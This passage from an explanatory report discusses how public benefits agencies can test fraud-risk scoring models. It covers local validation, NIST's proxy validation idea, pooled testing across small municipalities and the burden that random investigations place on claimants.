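The proposal is a two-page opinion piece without new data, and later work only partly supports it. Kopanitsa's results are a good reason to repeat tests, but the need for local adjustment seems to vary. *Before Sepsis Strikes* describes one surgical model, PERISCOPE, that improved when researchers adapted it to a new hospital, and another, GloSSI, that remained fairly stable without adaptation. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends a compromise in which hospitals use broadly trained models but validate them locally,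 adjust the thresholds if necessary and keep monitoring.

Agencies have two reasons not to copy the proposal exactly. First, a hospital learns many outcomes while treating patients, but an agency has to investigate people to learn whether their claims were correct. Results from elsewhere are therefore more useful to an agency, at least for rejecting a poor model before investigating anyone. Second, if an agency adjusts the model after the shadow run, its test results apply only to the old version, so it should set aside some investigated claims to test the new one.

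### Reusing tests from similar systems

Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024) propose nearly the opposite in *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a white paper published by the US standards agency NIST. They suggest reusing test results from similar systems when testing the real one would be dangerous, impossible or too expensive. For example, a developer could use a robot vacuum cleaner as a stand-in, or proxy, to test how a driverless vehicle avoids obstacles.

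The developer first compares the two systems' physical environments, purposes, operational characteristics (such as the risk to people), algorithms, and development techniques (such as the programming language). It then runs the same scenarios on both to confirm that they behave alike. Finally, it writes "misuse cases", which describe how something could go wrong, and tests them on the proxy.

The idea is attractive for agencies because investigations cost money and intrude on people's lives. If twenty similar offices have tested the same model with similar results, one more test may add little. But the method depends on how similarity is measured, as Laplante and colleagues acknowledge. Their five dimensions would not distinguish between two benefits offices with base rates of 20 and 2 percent. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets the highest rating for risk to people, the same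 as a driverless vehicle. They acknowledge that equivalent training data may be impossible to obtain, and they intend the process to supplement other testing. None of their examples involves scoring people for a public agency.

Bertsimas and colleagues' study of six hospitals provides better evidence that similarity matters. By itself, the difference between two hospitals' average outcomes predicted fairly well how badly calibrated a model from one would be at the other, with rank correlations of 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. But an agency would need some local outcomes to calculate this difference, and it can't tell from a correlation how small the difference must be before a local test becomes unnecessary.

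Misuse cases are easier to reuse than results. A source agency could pass on a list of known failures, such as a missing birth date that hides a family's history or a swapped code for men and women. The receiving agency could then check the model for these failures using invented claims, without affecting real claimants. NIST has also more recently favoured tests designed for a particular use. It is drafting a standard to help organisations design tests for specific systems, and UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes a method for tailoring tests to a system's real-world risks.

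### What a small agency can do

Testing a model takes people and data that a small agency may lack. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* lists the skills a health system needs, from making data compatible to local validation, monitoring and recalibration. A small agency may also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Nissewaard had about 2,300 people on social assistance. If 2 percent of them had incorrect claims, that would be 46 people, and even with 46 cases, a detection rate of 80 percent can be estimated only to within 12 percentage points.

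Small agencies can share the work. Ten municipalities that apply the same law could each investigate 29 flagged and 60 unflagged claims, which adds up to the 290 and 600 in the example. Together they would know the precision to within 4 percentage points, compared with almost 13 for one municipality alone. The pooled result applies to each member only if the members are alike, so they should also compare their individual results. If precision is 14 percent everywhere, a municipality has only about a 1 percent chance of finding no incorrect claims among its 29 flags. A municipality that finds none should investigate more claims before relying on the pooled result.

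The American College of Radiology already runs two shared services of this kind. AI-LAB lets hospitals evaluate models on their own data, and Assess-AI monitors models in use. An association of municipalities could run similar services for benefits models.

Rebuilding the model on local data would avoid the question of whether the original model transfers, but a small agency may not have enough cases. Totta Data Lab's rule of thumb was at least 50 proven cases. At a base rate of 2 percent, Nissewaard would have fewer than that in a year even if it found every incorrect claim. A rebuilt model is also a new model, so the agency would still have to meet criteria 5 to 9.

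Some agencies are better off without a model. An office that can investigate 100 claims a year would find about 14 incorrect ones with the score and 2 by random selection, but checking 600 unflagged claims would take its entire capacity for six years. Unless it can join a pool, it should select claims at random or rely on experienced staff.

### The harm of investigating people at random

At a base rate of 2 percent, about 98 of every 100 people in a random sample have done nothing wrong. El Aazani and colleagues point out that claimants find a re-examination stressful and may take the invitation as an accusation. Henderson and colleagues mention similar criticism of the IRS's random audits, which burden taxpayers who followed the rules.

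This is a serious drawback, but relying on an untested model has a similar one. In the example, the model flags 980 correct claims a year even when it works as intended. A test of 600 unflagged claims affects fewer people, and its results can lead the agency to withdraw a bad model. Random selection also treats people equally. The Dutch government stopped DUO's risk-based checks in June 2023. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, DUO has since relied on random samples, which give every student with the grant the same chance of a check.

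The agency can also make the investigations less unpleasant. El Aazani and colleagues suggest presenting them as help with getting a claim right, treating mistakes leniently and perhaps paying people a small amount for cooperating, as long as this doesn't affect their benefit. The agency can keep paying benefits during the check and look at records it already holds before asking for documents. It must treat flagged claimants and the random sample the same way, because a lighter check of the sample would find fewer errors and make the model look better than it is.

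In the example, even among flagged claimants, 86 of every 100 have done nothing wrong. If an agency considers its investigations too harsh for 600 randomly chosen people, it should make the investigations milder before using a score to select 1,140 people.
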